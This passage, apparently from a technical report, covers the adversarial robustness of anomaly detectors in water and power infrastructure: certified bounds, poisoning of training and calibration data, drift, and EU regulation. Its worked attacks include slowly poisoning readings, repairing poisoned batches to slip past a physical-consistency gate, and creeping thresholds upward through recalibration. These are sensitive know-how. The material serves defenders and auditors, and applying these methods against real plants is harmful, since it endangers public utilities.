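Su and Zhao note that the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the system estimates $p$ from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about $2.5\sigma$. At this confidence level, a system that issues one certificate a second could issue up to 86 wrong ones a day.

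For sensor data, a more basic problem is that the noise ignores the physical constraints. Take the earlier linear alarm, which has a score of $q_1 - q_2 - 2.8$. Noise on each meter gives the score a standard deviation of $1.414\sigma$, so the probability of an alarm is $\Phi(1.2 / 1.414\sigma)$ and the radius is

$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{1.2}{1.414\,\sigma} = 0.849.$$

The certified radius is exactly the length of the smallest change that silences the alarm, ignoring the balance. The smallest change that silences the alarm and satisfies the balance exactly has length 1.470, so the certificate is correct but covers only 58% of the physically relevant distance. The gap can be much larger, because if no balanced falsification changed the score, the relevant distance would be infinite but the certified radius would still be finite.

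Most of the noisy copies are also physically impossible. With $\sigma = 0.5$, only about 27% of them satisfy the pipe balance within 0.3, and far fewer would satisfy several balances at once. A neural network trained on real readings may behave unpredictably on such inputs, which lowers $p$ and shrinks the radius further.

For exact linear balances, the system could multiply the noise by the projection matrix $P$ so that the noise preserves them. In the example, this raises the radius to 1.470, but the certificate then covers only changes that preserve the balances. Attacks that exploit the tolerance would need separate treatment, and no single projection matrix works everywhere for nonlinear constraints.

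### What a certified bound leaves out

A proof covers only the region that the designer described, and that region is wrong if a constraint is wrong. Suppose an unrecorded branch takes 0.5 litres a second from the first pipe. Genuine readings would violate the balance, and the operator might widen the tolerance to 0.6 to stop the false alarms. The proof in the ReLU example requires a tolerance below 0.4, so it would no longer hold.

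Assumptions about access matter just as much. Suppose a proof assumes that the third meter is secure. If an intruder can reach that meter and make large changes, the readings $(9, 6.2, 2.8)$ balance and raise no alarm. The proof would then rest on a false assumption, even though its mathematics is correct.

The proof also covers only what happens between the network's inputs and its outputs. It does not cover a gateway that fills gaps with old values, a scaling factor that differs from the one used in training, or meters read several seconds apart. It also does not stop an intruder from blocking the alarm before it reaches the operator. Retraining the network requires a new proof.

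Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Rounding can also change the result when a score is very close to the threshold, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses limited precision. Requiring the certified score to clear the threshold by a small margin and confirming important results with a second verifier would reduce both risks.

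## Keeping data, thresholds and constraints trustworthy in operation

A test or proof covers the plant only as it was at the time. Afterwards, a detector can become unreliable without any change to its code. Attack records may end up in its next training set, a sensor may drift, or a contractor may add a pipe that the flow balance leaves out. The plant may also enter a legitimate but new state, such as the pandemic conditions that caused false alarms in Melbourne. However, an operator who responds by updating everything automatically risks training the detector to treat an ongoing attack as normal.

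### Attacks in the training data

An anomaly detector treats everything in its training data as normal. If the data include an attack that nobody noticed, or if someone recorded the wrong hours for a known one, the detector learns to accept it. Ozbek and colleagues measured the size of this effect in their August 2026 comparison of eleven detectors on SWaT.

They contaminated the normal training data by adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, or adding random noise to some of the normal records. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the normal training set. They then set each detector's threshold on clean, labelled data and tested the detector on clean records. The table gives the largest loss over all twelve combinations.

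| Detector | Basis of its score | F1 after clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density compared with nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 0.648 |
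| One-class SVM | Boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Histogram of each reading | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance to large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits needed to isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from a robust average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors that perform best after clean training perform worst after the most harmful contamination. LOF, ABOD and KNN fall to an F1 of 0.20 to 0.22, about what a detector would get by raising an alarm on every record. They compare each record with its nearest neighbours, so a few attack records in the training set are enough to make similar ones look normal. PCA, HBOS, the SVM and the isolation forest summarise the whole dataset, which changes little when a small share of it is contaminated.

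Adding random attack records did the most damage overall, and 1% was often enough. It cut KNN's F1 from 0.85 to 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44. Noise had little effect, but the study tested only one small noise level.

The losses apply to attacks that resemble one already in the training data. For most of the detectors, a random split put records from the same attacks into both the contaminated training set and the test set. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* that a single long attack makes up about 60% of SWaT's attack records. A detector that learns to accept that attack therefore loses most of its score. The test was lenient in other respects, since the thresholds came from clean, labelled data and nobody chose the added records to do the most harm to a particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues cite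 earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA, so PCA's good result here is better evidence of how it handles careless record-keeping than of how it would handle a skilled attacker.

Such an attacker gets another chance each time the model is retrained. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that an autoencoder retrained on new SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, from later that year, found that poisoning can succeed even when the detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker feeds in false readings that change gradually so that the detector will later miss a specific falsification, such as a low reported level in a full tank.

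### Admitting only physically consistent data

A physical check can screen training data against a standard that the detector did not learn. Nijsse and colleagues built such a check in September 2026 for federated learning, in which several utilities train a shared model without pooling their records. Each site trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them. Because the server never receives the data, it cannot check whether a site trained on falsified readings.

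The gate uses the flow and tank relations described earlier. For each relation $j$, with residual $r_j$, the tolerance is

$$\varepsilon_j = 1.5 \times Q_{0.999}(|r_j|),$$

or one and a half times the 99.9th percentile of the residual on clean data. The server admits a site to a training round only if at most 1% of the site's records violate any relation. The gate rejected none of 25 honest batches from three water datasets. The worst of them had violations in 0.51% of its records, so a limit of 0.5% would already have excluded an honest site.

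Nijsse and colleagues tested the gate by dividing SWaT's normal recording among ten simulated sites, three of them malicious. The malicious sites mixed recorded attacks into their data so that the shared autoencoder would learn to reconstruct them. With simple averaging, the poisoning did measurable damage in 11 of 20 runs, lowering recall on the chosen attacks in those runs by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The detector's overall F1 stayed at 0.77, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed the poisoning.

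An attacker who knows how the gate works can repair the poisoned data before submitting it. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the readings that brings every residual to at most 95% of its tolerance, leaving pump and valve states unchanged, and stops once fewer than 0.5% of the records break a relation or after 30 passes.

| | Five relations | Nine relations |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned batches admitted before repair | 40% | 5% |
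| Poisoned batches admitted after repair | 85% | 63% |
| Damage removed by the repair itself | 48% | 55% |
| Damage removed by repair and gate together | 58% | 78% |

Most of the benefit comes from the attacker's repair, which distorts the poisoned readings and makes them less effective. The gate excludes the batches that the attacker could not repair, but it added no statistically significant protection with five relations. With nine, it excluded an average of 1.1 of the three malicious sites, and the 78% has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 97%. Simple range limits might have helped further, because a flow meter in one repaired batch reads −62 cubic metres an hour.

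The gate may work less well elsewhere. Nijsse and colleagues chose the set of nine relations after the set of five had missed SWaT's ten-hour attack, which favours the larger set on this recording. Their attacker also made the smallest repair, whereas a stronger one would search for the most harmful data that still passes the gate. All the evidence on damage comes from SWaT. On WADI the poisoning did almost no harm, and on BATADAL the gate admitted every repaired batch.

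A malicious site could also submit honest data to the gate and train on different data. Nijsse and colleagues' method lets a site prove, without revealing its readings, that a random sample of its records satisfies the relations, but not that it trained on those records. The server therefore still needs to combine updates in a way that limits any one site's influence.

A single utility can use the same check more simply by running it on its own archive before each retraining. Accurate readings from unusual days still satisfy the balances, so the check can keep records that a filter for rare values would remove. It misses attacks that left the readings accurate, such as when an intruder opened a valve and the meters reported the resulting flow. Someone has to remove those hours by hand, using the incident log.

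### Attacks in the calibration data

An attack in the records used to set the threshold can raise it, even if the training data are clean. The conformal rule described earlier, with 999 calibration scores and a false-alarm rate of 1%, sets the threshold at the 990th smallest score. If ten of those scores come from an unnoticed attack and are higher than all the others, the 990th smallest score is the lowest of the ten, so the threshold rises to the level of the attack.

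*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proves, for particle physics, that the false-alarm guarantee still holds if contaminating records in the calibration set tend to score higher than normal ones. The test only becomes less sensitive. The paper calls this failing safe, which is reasonable when the main danger is announcing a particle that does not exist, but in a water plant lower sensitivity means missed attacks. The guarantee can also fail if an attacker chooses the contamination or if the contamination reaches the training data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes approximately cleaning the calibration set first, but in a plant an automatic cleaner may also delete records of rare legitimate states, which would then cause false alarms.

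Repeated recalibration makes the problem worse. Suppose an operator recalculates the tolerance of the pipe balance every month with the formula above, using only records that raised no alarm. The tolerance starts at 0.3 litres a second. An attacker who holds the imbalance just under 0.3 for slightly more than 0.1% of the month, or about three quarters of an hour, raises the 99.9th percentile to nearly 0.3 and the next tolerance to 0.45. Repeating this each month raises the tolerance to 0.68, 1.01 and, after four months, 1.52. Above 1.2, the balance no longer hinders the attack on the pipe alarm. Any scheme that recalibrates on records that passed the previous check has this weakness. Nijsse and colleagues avoid it by calibrating their gate only once.

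### Drift

A detector that is left unchanged can also become unreliable. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for five detectors so that 1% of SWaT's normal training records would exceed them. In the later attack recording, four of the detectors each flagged 78% to 80% of the normal records. The fifth, GeCo, which derives models of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. This is encouraging for defences based on process relations, but GeCo was poor at separating attacks from normal operation on WADI, so stable behaviour on normal data does not guarantee detection.

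Chemical analysers are a particular problem. Nijsse and colleagues attribute the large shift in SWaT's analyser readings to used-up reagents and dirty probes. When they excluded those channels and fixed a scaling fault, their detector's F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.76.

To decide when to update, Shi and colleagues measure how far a detector's $p$ residuals have moved from their normal mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

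$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_t - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r_t - \mu), \qquad D = \operatorname{median}_{\text{hours}} \left[ \frac{\operatorname{median}_t \, e_t}{p/2} \right].$$

If nothing has changed, $e_t$ averages $p/2$, so $D$ is around 1. The medians limit the effect of a short spike. The old reference was kept when $D$ was below 3, and investigating an update was recommended when $D$ was above 10.

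They compared three policies on 15 combinations of detector and dataset. Never updating gave an average AUC of 0.751, always updating gave 0.759, and updating only where $D$ was high gave 0.809. Unnecessary updates lowered GeCo's AUC on SWaT from 0.887 to 0.518, because the 12-hour update window included much of the 10-hour attack. A safeguard that paused updates while many alarms were active did not prevent this.

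The comparison used complete recordings, so it does not show how well an operator could apply the rule as data arrive. A long attack raises $D$ just as drift does, so a high value justifies an investigation but not, by itself, an update. The rule also failed on a chemical plant that runs in short batches, where only 5 of 17 recommended updates helped.

Resetting a detector's threshold can reduce false alarms without restoring its ability to detect attacks. Koistinen and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 2015 data from the SWaT testbed and ran it on normal data from 2017, where it raised three or four false alarms an hour. Resetting the threshold with the 2017 data brought false alarms under control on recordings from 2019, but the detector no longer caught attacks effectively. They suspect that the testbed's configuration had been changed, which a new threshold cannot correct,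 and recommend retraining in such cases. However, a version they retrained on the 2017 data did no better at detecting the 2019 attacks. The 2019 recordings contain only 11 attacks, so the evidence is limited, but it is a good reason to test updated detectors on attacks as well as normal data.

### Changes to the plant

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. Such changes can also make a physical constraint false, because the equation no longer describes all the pipes even though the underlying physical law still holds.

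If an unmetered branch again draws 0.5 litres a second, but from the third pipe upstream of its meter, the readings become $(10, 6, 3.5)$ and leave a constant residual of 0.5. If the operator widens the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.8 to stop the false alarms, the attacker's smallest unconstrained change gives $(9.4, 6.6, 3.5)$, which keeps the learned alarm from triggering. Its residual of −0.7 is within the wider tolerance, so the balance gives no protection against this attack. Correcting the equation to $q_1 - q_2 - q_3 = 0.5$ instead keeps the tolerance at 0.3 and the protection as it was. If the new flow varies, the connection needs its own meter.

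A constant residual could also come from a leak, a drifting meter or a falsified reading. The operator should find out which before changing the equation, because an offset that corrects for a falsified reading hides the attack permanently.

### Missing and degraded signals

Sensors and communication links fail far more often than they are attacked. Adversarial tests usually search for small harmful changes to a complete set of readings, so they show little about how a model performs when a third of its inputs are missing.

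Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues tested this for power-grid protection in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025). They simulated 9,022 short circuits on a 90-kilovolt grid with eight relays, each measuring current and voltage on all three phases. One neural network classified the type of fault, and another estimated its position along the line.

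| Signal problem | Classification F1 | Average position error (% of line length) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| One phase missing | 0.85–0.87 | About 9.8 |
| All voltages missing | 0.99 | 13.4 |
| All currents missing | 0.99 | 20.6 |
| Sampling reduced from 6,400 to 400 Hz | 0.985 | 8.2 |
| Sampling reduced to 100 Hz | 0.894 | 14.7 |

Losing one phase reduced the classification score by 12% to 14%, while losing every current or every voltage hardly affected it. This is probably because the classifier compares the phases with one another, which it can do with either currents or voltages if all three phases are present. Position estimates depended more on having both, and their error rose by 163% without currents and by 71% without voltages. (Oelhaf and colleagues attributed the rise of over 150% to voltage loss in an earlier abstract, but the results in the revised paper show that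 current loss caused it.) The location of the loss also mattered, since losing the second of three substations doubled the position error. Gaps of up to 20 milliseconds made almost no difference.

These results all come from one simulated grid. It is also unclear from the paper whether the tests used the original networks or new ones trained for each missing signal. An operator who suddenly loses a signal has only the original network, which may do worse than one trained without that signal.

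Good results on clean data do not predict how much performance a model will lose when its inputs are disturbed. In *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026), noise with a tenth of the signal's power cut the macro-F1 of a gradient-boosted tree model from 0.74 to 0.27, while a neural network stayed above 0.95 under every disturbance tested.

An attacker can also exploit missing data. In the attack-margin example, the balance limited an attacker who controls the first two meters to damage of 0.3. If the attacker can also block the third meter, the operator can no longer check the balance, and the possible damage rises to 1.8. A combined test should therefore remove each important reading in turn and run the adversarial attack on the rest. It should include the software that fills gaps, because repeating the last value can make a meter that has stopped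 reporting appear consistent with its neighbours.

### A maintenance procedure

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers data sources, poisoned data and drift together, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. For a plant with physical checks, the most useful habit is to link reviews to the engineering change process, so that nobody can close a work order before checking the physical relations affected by the work.

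| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| New or replaced pump, valve, pipe or meter | Every relation that contains it or crosses the same junction |
| Sensor recalibration, new units or scaling | Coefficients, offsets and tolerances |
| New control program or set-points | Rules that software enforces, such as pump switching levels |
| New sampling rate or network route | Relations between different moments, and the attacker's access budget |
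| Residual that stays on one side of zero | The meters themselves, for drift, leaks or falsification |
| New season or large customer | The learned model's thresholds, and any allowance for unmetered flow |

When a review shows that thresholds or tolerances need updating, the following order reduces the risk of learning an attack as normal.

1. Save the current model, constraints and thresholds where an intruder in the plant network cannot change them.
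2. Compare suspect sensors with something independent, such as a portable flow meter or a manual measurement of a tank level.
3. Choose calibration records that are old enough for an intrusion to have come to light. Nijsse and colleagues cite a Dragos figure of 42 days for the average time that ransomware groups spent inside industrial networks, so last week's data deserve little trust.
4. Remove known incidents, and screen the rest with the old tolerances and any relations that the change did not affect.
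5. Calculate the new values and compare them with those from commissioning as well as the most recent ones, because many small increases can add up. An engineer should be able to give a physical reason for every increase.
6. Test the updated system on stored attacks, including ones optimised against the new version, and run it beside the old one before switching over.

The system may raise many false alarms while the operator waits for data old enough to use. After planned work, the operator can shorten the wait by supervising a calibration period and taking independent measurements throughout.

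The tests in step 6 also show whether to retrain. If the detector still scores attacks higher than normal operation, a new threshold may be enough. For one of the detectors that Shi and colleagues tested on SWaT, a threshold based on recent scores cut false alarms from 80% of normal records to 3.3% while still catching 71% of attack records, which was better than updating the reference. If attack and normal scores overlap heavily, or if new equipment has changed how the readings relate to one another, the model needs retraining on screened data.

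*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending a detector's decisions after a change of operating regime until the detector has retrained on data from the new regime. In a plant, an intruder could imitate such a change to switch the detector off, so the suspension should require a matching work order or an operator's confirmation. It should also apply only to the learned model, because fixed limits, physical interlocks and any balance checks unaffected by the change can keep running.

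The same fallback is appropriate when the model loses a signal whose absence made it fail in testing, or when the only independently connected meter in a balance stops reporting. The operator should then be shown that protection is reduced, take manual readings at the affected point, and have a deadline for repairing the meter or moving the process to a safer state.

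## Judging whether the evidence is enough to deploy

An operator, auditor or regulator deciding whether to put a model into service usually has a mixture of test scores, plant drawings and maintenance plans, none of which is enough on its own. A low attack success rate means little if the tester assumed the wrong access budget for the attacker, and even a perfect detector is useless if nobody responds to its alarms.

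### The assurance case

An assurance case turns this material into a written argument. It states a claim, presents evidence, explains why the evidence supports the claim, and lists the remaining doubts. Safety engineers have long used such cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

A robustness claim has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The model is robust" is too vague, but a tester could disprove "An intruder who controls one pumping station cannot hide a tank overflow for more than ten minutes" by hiding an overflow for eleven.

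The argument breaks the claim into smaller statements. In this example, they are that the intruder can reach only that station's readings, that the testers searched hard enough for attacks, that the physical constraints hold, and that someone acts on the alarm. The claim depends on all of them being true, so each additional statement lowers confidence in it. Five independent assumptions that are each 95% likely have only a 77% chance of all being true.

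Doubts can concern the claim, the evidence, or the link between them. An undetected overflow contradicts the claim, and a mislabelled recording weakens the evidence. If all the pumping stations turn out to share a gateway, the test results no longer support the claim, but this is easy to overlook because the results themselves are still correct. A good case records whether each doubt is resolved, still open, or accepted, and names the person who accepted it.

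### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions adversarial examples by name. Under *Article 15* (European Commission), high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to do the same for robustness. The Commission is to encourage the development of ways to measure accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

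These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This date would apply to most models that read infrastructure sensors, if the Act counts them as high-risk at all. The date for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as pressure equipment, is 2 August 2028.

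A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter to municipal utilities. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital states whether retraining a model counts as a change of design.

It is harder to tell which systems count as safety components. The amended Act includes any component that is meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this rule, and Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* predicts that authorities will use them as a benchmark. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*,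 the draft applies the infrastructure category only where a government has designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* leave a lot of room for argument.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
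| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Anomaly detection in grid data, which an operator then checks | No |
| Grid incident detection that only sends warnings | No |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
| Monitoring of a grid's communication network purely for cyberattacks | No |

The second and third rows could describe the same software. For the warning system, the Commission reasons partly that a false warning would not cause an outage, but its example does not discuss an attacker who suppresses a true warning to hide an incident. Article 15 may not apply to a detector built only to find falsified readings, because cybersecurity tools are excluded.

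A high-risk system that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. This applies only to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers, so an auditor should check whether the declaration covers adversarial inputs.

### Guidance and industrial standards

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and eight partner agencies, including Australia's cyber agency, is voluntary but more practical. It advises operators to consider an established method before a learned model, and to test the model on separate equipment before connecting it to a live plant. The agencies also advise operators to know the conditions in which the model fails, compare its false alarms with the number of real events, and decide in advance how bad its output must get before they return to a system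 without AI. They recommend training staff to check the model against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what staff can see and hear.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for attacks. Its taxonomy classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These headings are useful for checking that a threat model is complete. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept, because this depends on the application.

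IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, comes closest to specifying an attacker. It divides a plant into zones and the connections between them, and gives each a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, level 2 covers intruders with simple means and general skills, level 3 covers those who know industrial systems and have moderate resources, and level 4 covers those with extensive resources. The system requirements, published in 2013, call for validating inputs that affect control, but they include no test for learned models. A zone plan is still a good basis for the access budget, since it shows which readings an intruder could reach together.

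None of these texts sets a robustness measure, tolerances for physical constraints, or an acceptable share of missed events. They also don't set an attack budget, meaning how many readings the attacker can change and how much computation the tester spends searching for an attack. The agencies' worked example, on predicting generator failures, limits network use to 80% of bandwidth and sets a target of cutting downtime by 25%, but includes no test with falsified readings. Any universal number would be hard to justify, because the consequences of missing a leak in a field and missing a chlorine overdose are so different. The operator therefore has to choose the numbers and justify them, preferably before seeing the test results.

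### A leak classifier with twenty sensors

All the numbers in this example are invented. A water utility wants a learned classifier to warn of burst pipes in three districts. A reservoir supplies the north and south districts through a shared main, and the east has its own well. Four controllers, one at the reservoir and one in each district, each send five readings. The classifier makes a decision every 15 minutes.

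| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 90% of bursts of 10 litres a second or more in the districts cause an alarm within an hour, even during an attack |
| Access budget | All five readings from any one controller |
| Attacker's knowledge | The process, the classifier, the constraint checks and all thresholds |
| Constraints | Reservoir balance; reservoir outflow equals north plus south inflow; well flow equals east inflow; pressure loss in each district's supply main matches its flow |
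| Flow tolerance | 3 litres a second, from a year of normal readings |
| False-alarm load | At most one a week |

The constraints all concern pipes upstream of the districts, so they still hold when a pipe bursts inside a district. A balance across the burst pipe would fail, and a check that rejected the readings that failed it would discard the evidence of the leak. The controller at the reservoir supplies the level and both flow readings for the shared main, so the claim excludes bursts there, and that main needs a separate case.

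Testers simulated 200 bursts in each district. They tried to hide each burst through each controller in turn, and counted the burst as missed if any attempt succeeded. They set the classifier to the same false-alarm load with and without the constraint checks.

| District | Missed without an attack | Missed under attack, no checks | Missed under attack, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 141 | 9 |
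| South | 5 | 128 | 12 |
| East | 4 | 200 | 200 |

The checks make a great difference in the north and south. An intruder in the north can understate the inflow by only about 3 litres a second before the reading disagrees with the reservoir meter, so a burst of 10 litres a second still looks like one of 7. If damage is measured by missed bursts, the attack margin in the north is 0.94. The margin in the east is zero, because every reading about the district passes through one controller. An intruder there can replay readings from an ordinary night, which satisfy all the constraints.

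The utility therefore gives the well's flow meter its own connection. When the test is repeated, the attacker hides 11 of the 200 eastern bursts. The claim allows 20 misses per district, and even with 12 misses in the south, the true miss rate there is below 10% with 95% confidence. However, this confidence accounts only for chance in which bursts the testers sampled, not for the possibility that a stronger attack would hide more. The testers double their search budget and find no further misses, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a certified bound.

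Another doubt is that the bursts came from a simulator. To check whether this matters, the utility opened hydrants on 12 nights, without an attack, and the classifier detected all 12 openings. With 12 detections out of 12, the utility can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is above 78%. Showing that the rate is above 90% would take 29 detections in a row, so the utility records this doubt as open and schedules more tests.

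The complete system raised 40 false alarms on a year of held-out data, or one for every 876 decisions. The network has about ten real bursts a year, so four alarms in five would be false. Checking the false alarms would take a crew 120 hours a year, at three hours per visit. The utility accepts this load because crews also find faulty meters on these visits.

If a constraint fails without explanation for more than an hour, or the well meter stops reporting, the utility falls back on reading the flow meters on site every night. The flows reported to the control room are not a safe substitute because an intruder may have falsified them. An attacker could trigger the fallback on purpose, so the utility has confirmed that its staff could keep up the nightly readings for two weeks.

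The utility will deploy the classifier as an adviser for a year, with the checks switched on and the well meter on its separate connection. The classifier may send crews out but not close valves, and the utility will keep its existing leak surveys.

A security test showing that a maintenance contractor's password opens all four controllers would reverse this decision. An intruder with that password could falsify 19 of the 20 readings and hide every burst in the north and south, because the reservoir meter's reading would no longer conflict with the false inflows. The classifier, the constraints and the attack results would be unchanged, but the access budget would be wrong. Giving each controller its own password could justify the decision again, if a new test confirmed that the controllers were separate.

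### A better model or another safeguard

No improvement to the model could have exposed the replayed night in the eastern district, so the money is better spent on information the intruder cannot alter. The independent well meter provided such information, but another pressure sensor on the district's controller would not have helped against this intruder.

Authenticating a reading proves that nobody changed it after its source signed it. The source attaches a code computed with a secret key, along with a time or counter so that an attacker cannot reuse old readings. This protects readings across the network links, the gateway and the archive, which no single extra meter can do. But it does not detect interference with the sensor itself, and if the controller signs the readings, an intruder there can sign false ones. Many older sensors send only an analogue current to the controller and cannot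 sign it, so protection often starts at the controller and leaves the signal from the sensor exposed.

A human check is slower, but it can be fully independent of the network. For example, a technician can collect new evidence by reading a meter on site or listening for a leak. Having an operator review every alarm on a screen is a weak safeguard against hidden events, because the operator sees the same falsified numbers and has nothing to review if no alarm is raised.

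A better model is more useful when the main problem is ordinary error. Halving the 40 false alarms would save 60 hours a year and probably make crews take the remaining alarms more seriously. A better model could also help against crude attackers who leave inconsistencies that the constraint checks miss.

### Should a learned model only advise?

Many engineers would let learned models advise on safety functions but not perform them. CISA and its partners come close to this view. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and they advise limiting how far it actively controls a plant without human involvement. They are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

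The best argument for the restriction is that safety engineering relies on failure rates. Under IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, a function that acts on demand must fail on fewer than one in ten demands to meet even the lowest integrity level. The leak classifier's claim allows failure in one case in ten, which just misses that limit, and the higher levels are ten to a thousand times stricter. More fundamentally, a failure rate describes faults that happen by chance, but an attacker who finds a set of readings that fools the model can use it every time. A float switch can also fail, but nobody can make it fail by sending false data over the network.

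Defenders of a larger role reply that advice can also do harm. If the utility cancels its leak surveys because the classifier has raised no alarm, the classifier's output has in practice determined a safety decision. The agencies themselves warn that staff may overlook problems the AI fails to detect and may lose the skills to work without it. Some functions also leave no time for a person to act on advice. Protection equipment in a power grid has to isolate a short circuit within a fraction of a second, so a learned model could only be useful there if it acted without waiting for a person.

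The reply shows that calling a system "advisory" is not enough, but it does not justify removing conventional protection. A reasonable compromise is to let a model add a protective action while a simple device can still act whatever the model outputs. This still needs care because an attacker could deliberately trigger the protective action, and closing a valve to stop a leak may also cut off a hospital. The leak classifier should only advise, because a crew can reach a burst before most of the harm is done.

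The legal classification depends heavily on the purpose the provider declares, so providers have an incentive to describe a model as advisory, which may let them avoid the high-risk duties. A regulator should ask what operators will do with the output, because the amended Act also covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

### Questions that expose a weak submission

An auditor can find most weaknesses by asking these questions, without repeating the tests. The questions require specific answers, and a vague answer may indicate a weakness.

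- **Which readings could an intruder change through one device, and who traced the connections?** "Up to 10% of sensors" suggests that nobody did.
- **What happens if the intruder reaches a second device?** A sudden collapse may be acceptable, but the operator should know about it.
- **Did the attacker in the tests know about the constraint checks, and did a longer search find more?**
- **How does the system perform with the checks switched off, at the same false-alarm load?**
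- **When did a constraint last fail in normal operation, and why?** "Never" may mean that the tolerance is too wide to detect anything.
- **How many separate events does the detection rate come from?** Ten thousand records from one long attack are one event.
- **What will staff stop doing once the model is running?** Any inspection that ends becomes part of the model's safety role.
- **Who can change a threshold, and who would notice?** An intruder with that access does not need an adversarial example.
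- **Which result would have stopped the deployment?** If the operator cannot name one, the tests probably had no influence on the decision.
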